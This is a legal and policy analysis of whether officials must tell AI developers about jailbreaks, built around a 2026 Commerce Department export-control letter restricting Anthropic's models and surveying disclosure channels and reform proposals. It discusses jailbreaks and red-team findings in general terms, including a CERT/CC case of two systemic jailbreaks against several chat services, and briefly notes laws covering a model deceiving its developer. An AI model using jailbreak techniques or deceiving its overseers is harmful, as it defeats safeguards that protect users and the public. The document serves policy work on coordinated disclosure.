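Officials can usually describe a flaw without exposing their source, but US law seldom requires them to. Before using the power that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June 2026, officials must conclude that a risk exists, but they do not have to tell the company which facts led them to that conclusion.

### The power behind the June letter

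The Export Control Reform Act became law on August 13, 2018, according to Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018). It is the permanent legal basis for the Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to control civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses.

Many of these controls are published as lists where any exporter can look up a product and a destination. BIS can also privately send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately. According to Just Security, Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to exporters of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular customers in China, and broader public restrictions often follow. A company can at least learn from an ordinary letter which customers worry the government, but the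 June letter covered every foreign person in the world.

Lutnick cited two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), part of a set of controls BIS introduced in January 2021 to keep American products from foreign military spies. Under the 2024 version, BIS could require a licence for an export "because there is an unacceptable risk" that it would reach a military-intelligence user in China, Russia or several other countries. The regulation defines such a user as an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed services, and gives Russia's GRU as an example. BIS does not have to name the user it suspects, describe its evidence or explain how the product would help that user.

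This may be why reporters who saw the same letter described it differently. Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. Reuters, in a story published by Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), reported that he acted because officials feared that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Lutnick apparently named the risk that the regulation requires but left out the facts behind it. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, points out that he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. An engineer could do little with this information, because the risk applies to any model that is good at hacking, whether or not anyone has found a jailbreak.

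The other provision was 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), which concerns "emerging and foundational technologies". Reuters quoted an export control expert who said Commerce had never used it. Under Section 4817, several departments first identify technologies that are essential to national security. They must consider public and classified information, weigh how controls would affect American development of the technology, and give the public notice and a chance to comment. Commerce then controls the export of technology "identified pursuant to" that process, and may use interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export".

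On a plain reading, the identification comes before the letter. Commerce could reply that "interim" controls would be pointless if it had to wait for public comments. Either way, this process would not have given Anthropic what it needed. In a public notice, Commerce would have explained why it considered a type of technology dangerous, but it would probably not have included a working jailbreak.

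### A right to reasons that comes late

Lutnick's letter set out how Anthropic could apply for a licence. An applicant under § 744.22 must tell BIS everything it knows about the military-intelligence use or user concerned. Anthropic would have had little to report, since officials had not told it whom they were worried about. BIS also starts with a presumption of denial when it reviews these applications.

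Applying for a licence would, however, have given the company a right to some explanation. Under BIS's general licensing rules, in 15 C.F.R. § 750.6, the bureau must tell an applicant that it intends to refuse and why. It must also give the specific considerations behind the decision, as far as national security and foreign policy allow. The applicant then has 20 days to respond. BIS can impose the licence requirement itself without giving a comparable explanation. An application can also take months, whereas Anthropic negotiated its way out of the controls in 18 days.

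Most federal agencies have to explain their decisions because the Administrative Procedure Act lets courts set aside those that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". In practice, to survive a challenge, an agency has to show that it looked at the evidence and reasoned from it. Section 4821 exempts nearly everything Commerce does under the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on public comment, hearings and court review. According to the National Academies, the export law of 1979 had a similar exemption and was the only major export control statute to have one.

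As an exception, BIS must give notice and offer a formal hearing before it can impose a civil penalty for breaking an export rule. A company that received an "is informed" letter would therefore be entitled to this hearing only if BIS sought to penalize it for defying the letter. Few companies would defy a letter to get a hearing, because deliberate violations are also crimes.

Courts can still hear claims that the government violated the Constitution or exceeded its legal powers. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court said that claims of the second kind rarely succeed. Such claims also test whether Commerce had the power to act, not whether its evidence was sound.

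Congress gave itself somewhat better rights to information than it gave companies. Commerce must report to several committees at least every 180 days on what it has done under § 4817, so an action taken on June 12 should appear in a report by December 9, 2026. The president must also explain proposed changes to the export regulations to two committees in advance, but this duty does not cover a letter to one company, because such a letter does not amend the regulations.

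### What the head of BIS told Congress

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, answered questions about the letter at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns beforehand. Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When members asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

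This makes the lack of detail in June harder to justify, because officials with their own evaluation had more to pass on than the contents of a phone call. Someone had presumably written down what the testers tried and what the model did, and Commerce could have sent Anthropic a summary. But Kessler did not say when the evaluation was done or what it covered. Commerce had reportedly tested Fable 5 before its release and found no significant concerns, so he may have meant a hurried second test on June 11 or 12. The evaluation may also have assessed the model's general hacking ability, in which case it might not have identified a flaw for Anthropic to fix.

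Kessler also testified that the order had gone through no interagency review and that the law did not require one. The departments of State, Defense and Energy would have reviewed an application from Anthropic to supply even one foreign customer, but they did not have to approve the "is informed" letter that made a licence necessary.

His answer covered the usual procedure for these letters but did not explain how Commerce could rely on § 4817 if no group of departments had identified AI models as an emerging technology. Lutnick also cited § 744.22, which does not require that identification, so the letter might be valid under that section alone.

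Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies. The Cato Institute had made a related objection in June, accepting that officials sometimes have to withhold information but arguing that companies must be able to learn the rules in time to follow them. Kessler did not seem troubled by the uncertainty. He told the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process in the president's June executive order.

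### Is using a model an "export"?

Lawyers have argued mainly about whether Commerce had this power. People who use Fable 5 send prompts to a server and receive answers, but the model itself stays on the server. Mayer Brown notes that under BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to remote use. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, takes the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover such use. Commerce might reply that access amounts to a transfer because a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers. Harvard Law Review finds this argument strained, because BIS does not treat the mere possibility of extracting technology as a release of it.

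How much Commerce had to explain depends partly on what it thought Anthropic was exporting. If the export was the whole model, a general judgement about the model's abilities might be enough. Rozenshtein suggests that the export could instead be the model's dangerous answers, because the regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items. On that theory, Commerce would have to say which controlled items the answers help someone build or use, but the letter identified none. A developer told that officials were worried about one type of intrusion software, for example, would know the kind of harm involved and could begin testing.

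Rozenshtein adds that concern about certain answers would not by itself justify cutting off all foreign use. Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not be trusted to block those answers, which it could hardly do without discussing the jailbreak.

### The lawsuit

Anthropic did not sue over the June letter, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. Legion makes software for managing lawsuits, and it lost access to Fable 5 partly because it employs developers in Canada. On June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (*Legion Legaltech v. United States*). It argued that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud (TechRadar, *'Way out of line'*), and that the order went beyond both the Export Control Reform Act and the law on emergency economic powers (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026).

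A victory for Legion would not necessarily have revealed the specific concern. In an ordinary challenge to an agency, the government files a record of the material it considered, which often shows the real reasons. Because § 4821 removes ordinary review, the government could argue that it does not have to file one. A judge could also decide that remote use is not an export without asking what Amazon found.

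Lutnick lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, so the government can argue that the court has nothing left to decide. Legion's best reply is that he kept the right to reimpose them. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Lutnick's June 30 letter sets no criteria for reimposing the controls and promises no notice, hearing or appeal. No ruling on Legion's claims appears to have been published.

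### What members of Congress asked

On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions and asked for answers by June 26. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026), offered to hear sensitive material in a classified meeting. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reported that the government had not yet officially explained the order. No written reply appears to be public, but officials have since touched on several of the questions elsewhere.

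| What the lawmakers asked | What officials have said in public |
|---|---|
| Did Commerce follow the interagency and public notice process? | Kessler said there was no interagency review and no need for one. |
| Which technical evaluations supported the decision, and who carried them out? | Kessler pointed to CAISI but described no test and no result. |
| Do other available models have the same capability? | An unnamed official told Axios that other companies' models did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. |
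| Did the developer receive the factual basis for the concern and a chance to fix the problem? | Sacks, by then an outside adviser, said officials had asked for a fix. No official has described giving Anthropic the facts in writing. |
| What would it take to lift the controls? | Lutnick's June 30 letter listed Anthropic's commitments, but no standard for other companies. |

Lutnick explained slightly more of his legal reasoning in his letter of June 26, which let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that Commerce had evaluated the models' "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place. This matches the risk he had cited on June 12 but adds no detail about it.

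### When the evidence is secret

The Constitution sometimes requires disclosure even when no statute does. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government from taking property without "due process of law", and a case about wind farms is the leading one on what this means when national security is involved.

In 2012, Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon, close to airspace the US Navy used for training. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of departments that reviews foreign purchases for security risks, told Ralls to stop building. President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell the projects. Neither explained the danger or showed Ralls any evidence.

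In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that this was unconstitutional. The government had to tell the company about the action, give it "access to the unclassified evidence on which the official actor relied", and let it respond. The law barred courts from reviewing the president's decision to block the purchase, but the judges held they could still review how he had reached it.

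If that rule applied to the June order, Anthropic could have demanded whatever Amazon had given the government, provided officials relied on it. A private company's research paper is unlikely to be classified. CAISI's test results might not be either, though the government could easily classify them.

There are several reasons to doubt that *Ralls* would have helped much:

- Ralls lost the use of land and projects it already owned. Anthropic kept its models and lost permission to supply them to foreigners, and the Supreme Court held in 1904, in *Buttfield v. Stranahan*, that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. Anthropic could answer that the order also reached its own employees and customers inside the United States.
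- The ruling does not cover classified evidence. Judges may read such evidence in private and uphold a decision on the strength of it, while the company never sees it.
- In an emergency, the government can often act first and hold the hearing later.
- Ralls waited about 22 months for its ruling, and then had to go back to the lower court to get the evidence. A jailbreak would be long out of date by then.

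The federal appeals court for the western states, including California, where Anthropic is based, has required somewhat more. In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Treasury* (2012), a charity challenged the government's decision to freeze its assets over alleged links to terrorism. The court held that officials should have promptly given the charity their reasons and considered ways to reduce the effect of secret evidence, such as writing an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance see it. These measures resemble the tearline and the cleared briefing. The charity still lost on this point because the judges concluded that better notice would not have changed the result.

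### The notice rules in the Pentagon's case

Congress can write a duty to explain into a national security law, and did so in 41 U.S.C. § 4713, one of the laws that the Pentagon used against Anthropic earlier in 2026. That section lets an agency exclude a supplier from certain purchases because of a supply-chain risk, such as the possibility that someone will sabotage its product. The appeal in Washington, in which the trade group ACT (2026) filed a brief, concerns a notice under this section.

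Before excluding a supplier, the agency must normally tell the supplier that officials have recommended excluding it. The agency must also share the information behind the recommendation, as far as national security and law enforcement allow, and give the supplier 30 days to argue against it. The head of the agency must then find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. In an urgent case, the agency can exclude the supplier first, but it must complete the steps it skipped as soon as practicable.

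If the June order had followed these rules, Lutnick could still have sent the letter that afternoon. Within days or weeks, he would have had to give Anthropic the shareable part of his evidence and a decision on whether a milder measure, such as stricter classifiers, would be enough. The national security exception is broad, so officials could still have withheld the technique, but they would have had to claim the exception for each piece of information, which is harder than saying nothing.

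The supply-chain dispute also went to court under a second law, with a different result. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model" (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). In September, a divided appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under § 4713, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. That ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

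The judges disagreed about the result, but in each case the government had stated a fear they could check against the evidence. A judge reviewing the June letter would have found only a general risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence.

### The European Union's rule

The European Union requires much more explanation when it restricts a model. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that does not comply can face a fine. Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, an older law on enforcing product safety, adapted as needed for AI models.

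Under Article 18, any measure "shall state the exact grounds on which it is based". The authority must send it to the company without delay and explain how and by when the company can challenge it. Before taking the measure, the authority must also give the company a chance to be heard, with at least 10 working days to prepare.

If a case is too urgent to hear the company first, the authority may act, but it must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure. It must still state the exact grounds from the start. A Commission order that cited only a risk of misuse by foreign armed forces would probably not meet that requirement.

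The provider may also learn something earlier. Under the Act, a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a dangerous model, and the alert must describe the facts and the reasons for concern. If the Commission then wants access to evaluate the model, it must tell the provider why.

Under the Act's timetable, Article 94 and the Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models apply from August 2, 2026, about seven weeks after the Commerce Department's letter. They are so new that nobody yet knows how much detail "exact grounds" requires. The Commission probably has to state its specific concern, because a company cannot challenge a finding it has not seen. It is less likely to have to share the prompts that reproduce the problem. It could describe the type of jailbreak and the harm it allows, and keep the prompts for a held-out test.

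In a 2013 case about Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on a terrorism sanctions list, the EU's Court of Justice held that authorities must give individual, specific and concrete reasons for listing someone. They could withhold some evidence from that person if security required it, but they had to show it to the court and might have to give the person a summary instead.

The AI Act also leaves national security to the member states. If a French or German intelligence agency learned of a jailbreak, Article 94 would not require it to tell anyone.

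### When a government does nothing

All of these duties begin when a government acts against a company. If officials learn of a jailbreak and keep it to themselves, no general US law obliges them to tell the developer. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process is a policy, not a law, and it probably doesn't cover jailbreaks. US intelligence agencies do have a "duty to warn" under a 2015 directive, but it covers threats to kill, seriously injure or kidnap particular people or groups. A jailbreak that might someday help a stranger build a weapon is too remote a threat to trigger that duty.

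A developer or a victim would also struggle to sue the government for not disclosing a flaw. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not generally require the government to protect people from harm by private parties. The federal law that allows negligence claims against the government excludes claims over decisions that involve policy judgement, and a decision to keep a flaw secret for intelligence reasons would almost certainly involve such judgement.

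The law closest to this subject is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It required intelligence, defence, justice and homeland security officials to write procedures for sharing information about cyber threats with companies, including classified information for staff with clearances. But the Act left officials to decide what to share in any given case, and it provides that nothing in it creates a duty to share or to warn.

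The Act helps companies more directly, by protecting those that share threat information, with the government or with one another, from many lawsuits and antitrust claims. This protection may not cover reports of jailbreaks. The protected information includes any method of "defeating a security control", which could describe a jailbreak, but the Act defines a security control as something that protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system or its data. A safeguard that stops a model from explaining how to attack someone else's computer arguably does none of these. A company in Amazon's position therefore could not be sure that the Act protected a report about a rival's model, although protection would be more likely if the report also described ordinary software flaws.

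Congress set the Act to expire on September 30, 2025. It lapsed for several weeks during that autumn's government shutdown, and Congress revived it through short extensions attached to spending bills, one of which ran until September 30, 2026. Companies keep the Act's protection after that date only if Congress extends it again. Another lapse would make little difference to a developer waiting to hear from the government, because the Act never gave developers a right to be told.

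## Which channels and rules govern the exchange, and what has been proposed?

US law seldom requires officials to tell a developer about a jailbreak, so the exchange depends mostly on voluntary channels. The table lists the main ones. None of them fits a situation in which a government holds someone else's finding while deciding whether to restrict the model.

| Channel | What it carries | Direction | What it leaves out |
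|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements with CAISI and UK AISI | Early access to models, and the testers' findings | Both ways, between a developer and a testing body | Findings that other people bring to officials |
| The voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 | Access to the most capable models before release | Mainly developer to government | Unknown, because the framework is secret |
| VINCE, the reporting platform that CERT/CC runs | Software flaws and some jailbreaks | Finder to CERT/CC, then to affected vendors | Any promise of speed |
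| Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse | Software flaws that AI models discover | Companies and agencies to the clearinghouse, then to vendors | Jailbreaks, apparently |
| The Frontier Model Forum's agreement | Jailbreaks, threats and dangerous capabilities | Among six companies | Governments and all other developers |
| Developers' own reporting programmes | Whatever each developer accepts | Finder to one developer | Other affected developers |
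| FLARE-AI, an online reporting form | Any flaw in an AI system | Finder to several organisations at once | Most developers, at its launch |

### Testing agreements and Executive Order 14409

In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later renamed CAISI. The institute got access to major new models before and after release, and said it planned to give the companies feedback on safety. UK AISI works with both companies on similar voluntary terms. This cooperation led to the detailed reports of 2025 and 2026, but it covers only what the testers find themselves. No published agreement specifies who should tell the developer when someone else brings a finding to a cabinet secretary, as Amazon's chief executive did in June.

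President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5. Under the order, the director of the NSA uses a classified test to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and help officials choose those partners.

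Under the order, officials should share their assessments of a model's hacking ability with developers "as appropriate". This is the closest it comes to requiring officials to tell a developer what they have found. The order does not mention jailbreaks or safeguards, so officials could comply fully without ever reporting a jailbreak. It also creates no right that a company could enforce in court.

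A voluntary framework was supposed to provide the details, and the administration finished it by its August 1 deadline. Officials would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Stan (2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*) writes that the big companies had read it while open-source developers had largely been left out, and that groups on both the left and the right wanted it published.

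The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September. The White House's cyber office then declined to release the most important ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The framework may contain a promise to tell developers what government testers find, but the public cannot check.

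### Does Gold Eagle accept jailbreaks?

The new federal clearinghouse probably does not cover jailbreaks, which are ways past a model's safeguards. The executive order instructed several agencies to form a clearinghouse for "software vulnerabilities", and the White House launched it as Gold Eagle on July 14, 2026. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that the Treasury houses it. The Pentagon and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, a different body from CAISI) help run it. The White House (2026) announcement describes flaws in software and networks and does not mention jailbreaks. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, also describes a system for software flaws that AI has discovered. An ordinary software bug in an AI product would presumably qualify.

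Gold Eagle discloses flaws through VINCE, the reporting platform of the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), and people can also report jailbreaks to VINCE separately. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes a precedent. Two people each reported a jailbreak that worked, with almost the same wording, on at least seven companies' services. CERT/CC notified five of the companies on March 6, 2025, Meta on March 18 and X on April 8. It published a general description of both techniques on April 25, which gave most of the companies 50 days' notice and X only 17.

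The published note lists a reply from only one company, DeepSeek, which called the finding a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in the system's architecture. But CERT/CC reports that various vendors changed their services to block the technique. CISA sponsored this work, so a federally backed body has already told AI developers about specific jailbreaks and given them time to respond.

CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* covers AI. CISA aims to inform everyone involved at the same time. If a vendor does not respond, CISA may publish as early as 45 days after first trying to reach it. Reports that arrive this way are exempt from the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, so its interagency board cannot decide to keep them secret. If Amazon had used VINCE, its finding would have gone to people whose job is to inform the vendor, which is not part of the Treasury Secretary's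 job.

Those people may be slow, however. Katie Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC cannot afford enough analysts to run a programme of Gold Eagle's size. The outlet adds that reports could wait weeks or months. A company can often tolerate that delay for an obscure software flaw, but Fable 5 had been public for only three days when the government acted. Moussouris also warned that a central store of unfixed flaws would be a "juicy target" for hackers. Officials told The Record in July that they were still building a way to share information about flaws without leaks.

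### Channels between companies and from outside finders

Anthropic and Amazon already had a formal way to exchange jailbreaks in June. Both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members signed a voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the other participants as Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement explicitly covers jailbreaks, and recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security, such as improving their defences or testing their models.

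In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities and whole collections of jailbreaks under the agreement. The Forum has not published how many they exchanged or how quickly members acted on them. In May it was still exploring how to share information with governments. No published account of the events of June mentions the agreement, so Amazon may have sent its paper to Anthropic some other way.

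Outsiders who find a vulnerability mostly depend on each developer's own programme. The most open is probably Anthropic's channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which it set up after the June order. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that the channel pays nothing, but that finders may report the same jailbreak to other companies and publish once they agree on the timing with Anthropic. An official could also submit a finding there.

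Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and found that only three accepted anonymous reports. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. FLARE-AI, the form Longpre and colleagues built, requires six. Finders can also download their report and deliver it outside the system. At the July 1 launch, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) acknowledged in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports. When a report reaches CERT/CC, its staff decide whether to arrange disclosure to the affected companies.

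### What developers must tell governments

The existing duties require developers to inform governments. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include a theft of model weights that leads to injury or death, actual harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

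New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives large developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. In the European Union, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

A jailbreak alone usually falls outside California's definition of a reportable incident. Amazon's finding involved no injuries or stolen weights, so Anthropic would not have had to report it. The state must let members of the public report incidents, but the statute does not require officials to pass those reports to the developer. Federal law, including the law on export controls and information sharing, imposes no such duty either.

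Anthropic has promised more than these laws require. Its June 30 commitments go beyond notifying officials of significant jailbreaks:

- **Before release:** for models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, officials get early access to both the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff working beside the government's testers.
- **After release:** officials see Anthropic's reports on misuse before the public does, and the company takes part in the clearinghouse that became Gold Eagle.
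- **Research:** Anthropic sets up teams for shared government priorities and provides computing power for government testing.
- **Standards:** the company works with officials and rivals on a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic lists nothing that the government promised in return, but it asks for "a durable, transparent process" and for regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. The commitments are voluntary in form, but Lutnick gave similar ones as his reasons for lifting the controls, and he kept the power to reimpose those controls.

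Officials have made it fairly clear that they expect developers to bring their most capable models to the government before release, fix a reported problem or pause access at once, and report malicious activity. Jeffrey Kessler's testimony suggests that BIS might punish a company for ignoring a formally voluntary process.

Officials have said much less about how they will treat a developer that receives a warning. On July 15, the day after Gold Eagle's launch, NSA (2026) announced guidance, written with CISA and foreign partners, on how organisations should work with security researchers. Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* describes it as advice on best practices for disclosure. The guidance is for organisations that receive reports, but agencies that send them could adopt much of it, starting with a named contact and a prompt explanation.

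Demanding ever more from developers also carries a risk. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if taking part in an exchange exposes them to formal reporting duties. The June order may discourage them even more, because Amazon's warning about a partner's product ended in an export control.

### A standing process inside government

CNAS proposed on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline, that CAISI and the NSA run a permanent process for jailbreaks. It would work in six steps:

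1. CAISI and the NSA receive every new report, whichever official heard of it first.
2. Their staff reproduce the attack and try variations of it.
3. They run the attack against other companies' models.
4. They judge its severity on CNAS's four axes.
5. They inform the rest of the government.
6. They decide when the public can learn of it without added risk.

The government would then choose a response in proportion to the risk. For a minor problem, the developer would patch the one jailbreak. For more serious problems, it might redesign its safeguards, limit access to users who have verified their identity, or close public access. Officials could also help likely victims protect themselves, for example by strengthening the networks attackers are likely to target. CAISI and the NSA would also meet model providers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead. These meetings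 would also help officials and providers get to know each other before an emergency.

The plan's main strength is that officials would run the attack before deciding how to respond. Its main weakness for developers is that CNAS does not specify when they would hear of the report or how much they would be told. A patch requires telling the developer something, but officials could follow all six steps and still send only a warning without details at the end. CNAS also sets no deadlines.

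The choice of agencies also has drawbacks. CAISI belongs to the department that imposed the June order, and the NSA has reasons to keep some flaws for itself. If the NSA dominated the process, companies might be less willing to report to it.

### A clearinghouse outside government

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would prefer an independent organisation to act as an intermediary, modelled on CERT/CC. They criticise AI companies for copying the worst recent habits of software security instead of its better traditions.

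Barton-Cooper and Gleave object mainly to secrecy agreements. Anthropic's bounty programme for biological, chemical and similar jailbreaks forbids participants to disclose their findings without consent, "even resolved ones". OpenAI's secrecy terms cover every prompt, answer, finding and message. In ordinary coordinated disclosure, by contrast, the embargo lasts a few months and the finder may still warn other affected companies privately. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the AI agreements protect companies' reputations more than they protect the public. They also suspect that companies are reluctant to answer reports because a written record might later help someone prove negligence in a lawsuit.

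Secrecy is useful here because a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a weapon may still work on another company's model after the first company has fixed the problem, and some of the answers would stay dangerous forever. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would therefore keep harmful answers and full prompts secret, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a deadline. Under their proposal, anyone who finds a vulnerability could tell governments and other affected developers at any time. Developers would also run reporting programmes all year, for all serious harms, and publish the criteria they use to grade reports.

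The clearinghouse would come later. It would verify finders' identities, accept their reports and grade the jailbreaks with help from outside specialists. It would then notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies simultaneously, under an embargo that allows "reasonable time to fix". Companies could also use it to share training data for their classifiers. When the embargo ended, the finder would get public credit and a payment from a fund financed by the companies. The clearinghouse would also publish figures on how often people find jailbreaks in each model, how serious they are and how long repairs take.

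Under this arrangement, the developer would get the full report and know that officials have the same one, which the government process does not ensure. But Moussouris's objection to VINCE also applies, because a single store of working jailbreaks would attract thieves. The organisation would depend on money from the companies it grades, and someone would have to decide which governments are "relevant" for a model used worldwide.

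An earlier proposal focused on the people who find flaws. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper by 34 specialists in machine learning, law, security and policy, recommends a standard form for flaw reports and rules of conduct for finders, such as protecting real users' privacy and giving the developer a chance to fix the flaw before they publish it (summarised in Longpre and Appel, 2025, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*). Developers would accept reports on a wide range of flaws and offer a safe harbour, promising not to sue or ban people who test their systems in good faith. Where one flaw affects many companies, a Disclosure Coordination Center would pass the report to all of them.

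FLARE-AI has since put the standard form and part of the routing into practice. Myers reports in *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* that the team was also talking to partners about a trial of the Center. The standard form would be useful to independent researchers, officials and Amazon alike, but the safe harbour matters most to independent researchers, since Amazon has its own lawyers.

### Who should hear first?

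The custom in software security is to tell the developer about a vulnerability first. Only the developer can change the model, and each additional person who knows the technique might leak it. The usual objection is that the developer may play down the finding or delay acting on it. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several companies and has found that they listen but dispute how severe the problems are and decide for themselves when to fix them.

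Telling the government and the developer at the same time makes it harder for the developer to suppress a report and gives officials time to prepare for attacks. But officials with the power to shut down a product may do so before the developer has had time to respond. A finder who expects that may hesitate to report, especially one who works with the developer.

Telling the government first and the developer later is hard to defend. Officials who want a few hours to check a report could check it just as well after forwarding it. An exception makes sense when an employee reports that the developer is hiding a flaw. Officials would then need to protect the employee and secure evidence before contacting the company.

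A sensible rule would let finders report minor jailbreaks to the developer alone but have them report serious ones to the developer and the government at the same time. Whichever of the two received a report would ask whether the other had it, and pass it on if not. This would take one phone call, and it would work even if a chief executive chose to report to a cabinet secretary.

### What must a warning contain, and how soon must each side answer?

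Neither CNAS nor Barton-Cooper and Gleave set a minimum for what a government's own warning must contain. The clearinghouse plan has little need for one, because developers would receive the finder's report. When a warning comes directly from officials, a reasonable minimum would be to answer the short questions a developer should ask on the first call, such as which product and field of harm are involved, and to give the general kind of technique and the name of a technical contact.

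Developers told the designers of FLARE-AI that they need to know a model's version and how the user accessed it, as well as its name, because the same Claude model is available through Anthropic's website, its programming interface and other companies' products.

Officials sometimes won't know these details or won't be able to share them. They could then write "unknown" or "withheld", so that the developer knows which it is. A stricter norm would require a reproduction of the vulnerability before officials could demand that a developer withdraw a model. That would be too strict in a real emergency, but it would be fair to require one within a day or two if officials want the model to stay offline.

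Existing deadlines offer little guidance, because CISA's 45 days and New York's 72 hours serve different purposes and are much longer than the 90 minutes officials gave Anthropic. Under one possible timetable, the developer would acknowledge a warning within an hour and take a temporary measure the same day. Officials would provide the minimum information with the first call and, within 24 hours, either the reproduction or a reason for withholding it. The deadline for a permanent fix would depend on severity.

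The Frontier Model Forum argues, fairly, that tight deadlines produce unreliable reports if they are set as though someone has already analysed the cause. The short deadlines should therefore apply to passing on what people know, and an explanation of why the jailbreak works can follow later.

### Who judges severity, and may a competitor report?

Developers know their own safeguards best, but a high rating embarrasses them and may cost them money. CNAS would have CAISI and the NSA assign the rating, though their colleagues may already want the model offline. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would rather leave it to specialists at the clearinghouse. Until the clearinghouse exists, they would let an independent expert hear appeals against a developer's rating. The company's leaders would have to approve any override of the expert, and published statistics would include those overrides.

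The two sides disagreed in June about what to measure, so an outside judge would have to report both what a jailbreak has produced and what it might make possible.

Amazon's role raises the question of whether a company with a commercial interest should be able to report vulnerabilities at all. The Frontier Model Forum counts Amazon among the companies at the frontier of AI development, so Amazon is Anthropic's competitor as well as its investor. A false alarm about Fable 5 might help Amazon's own models but would hurt its investment, and nobody outside Amazon can tell which mattered more, if either did.

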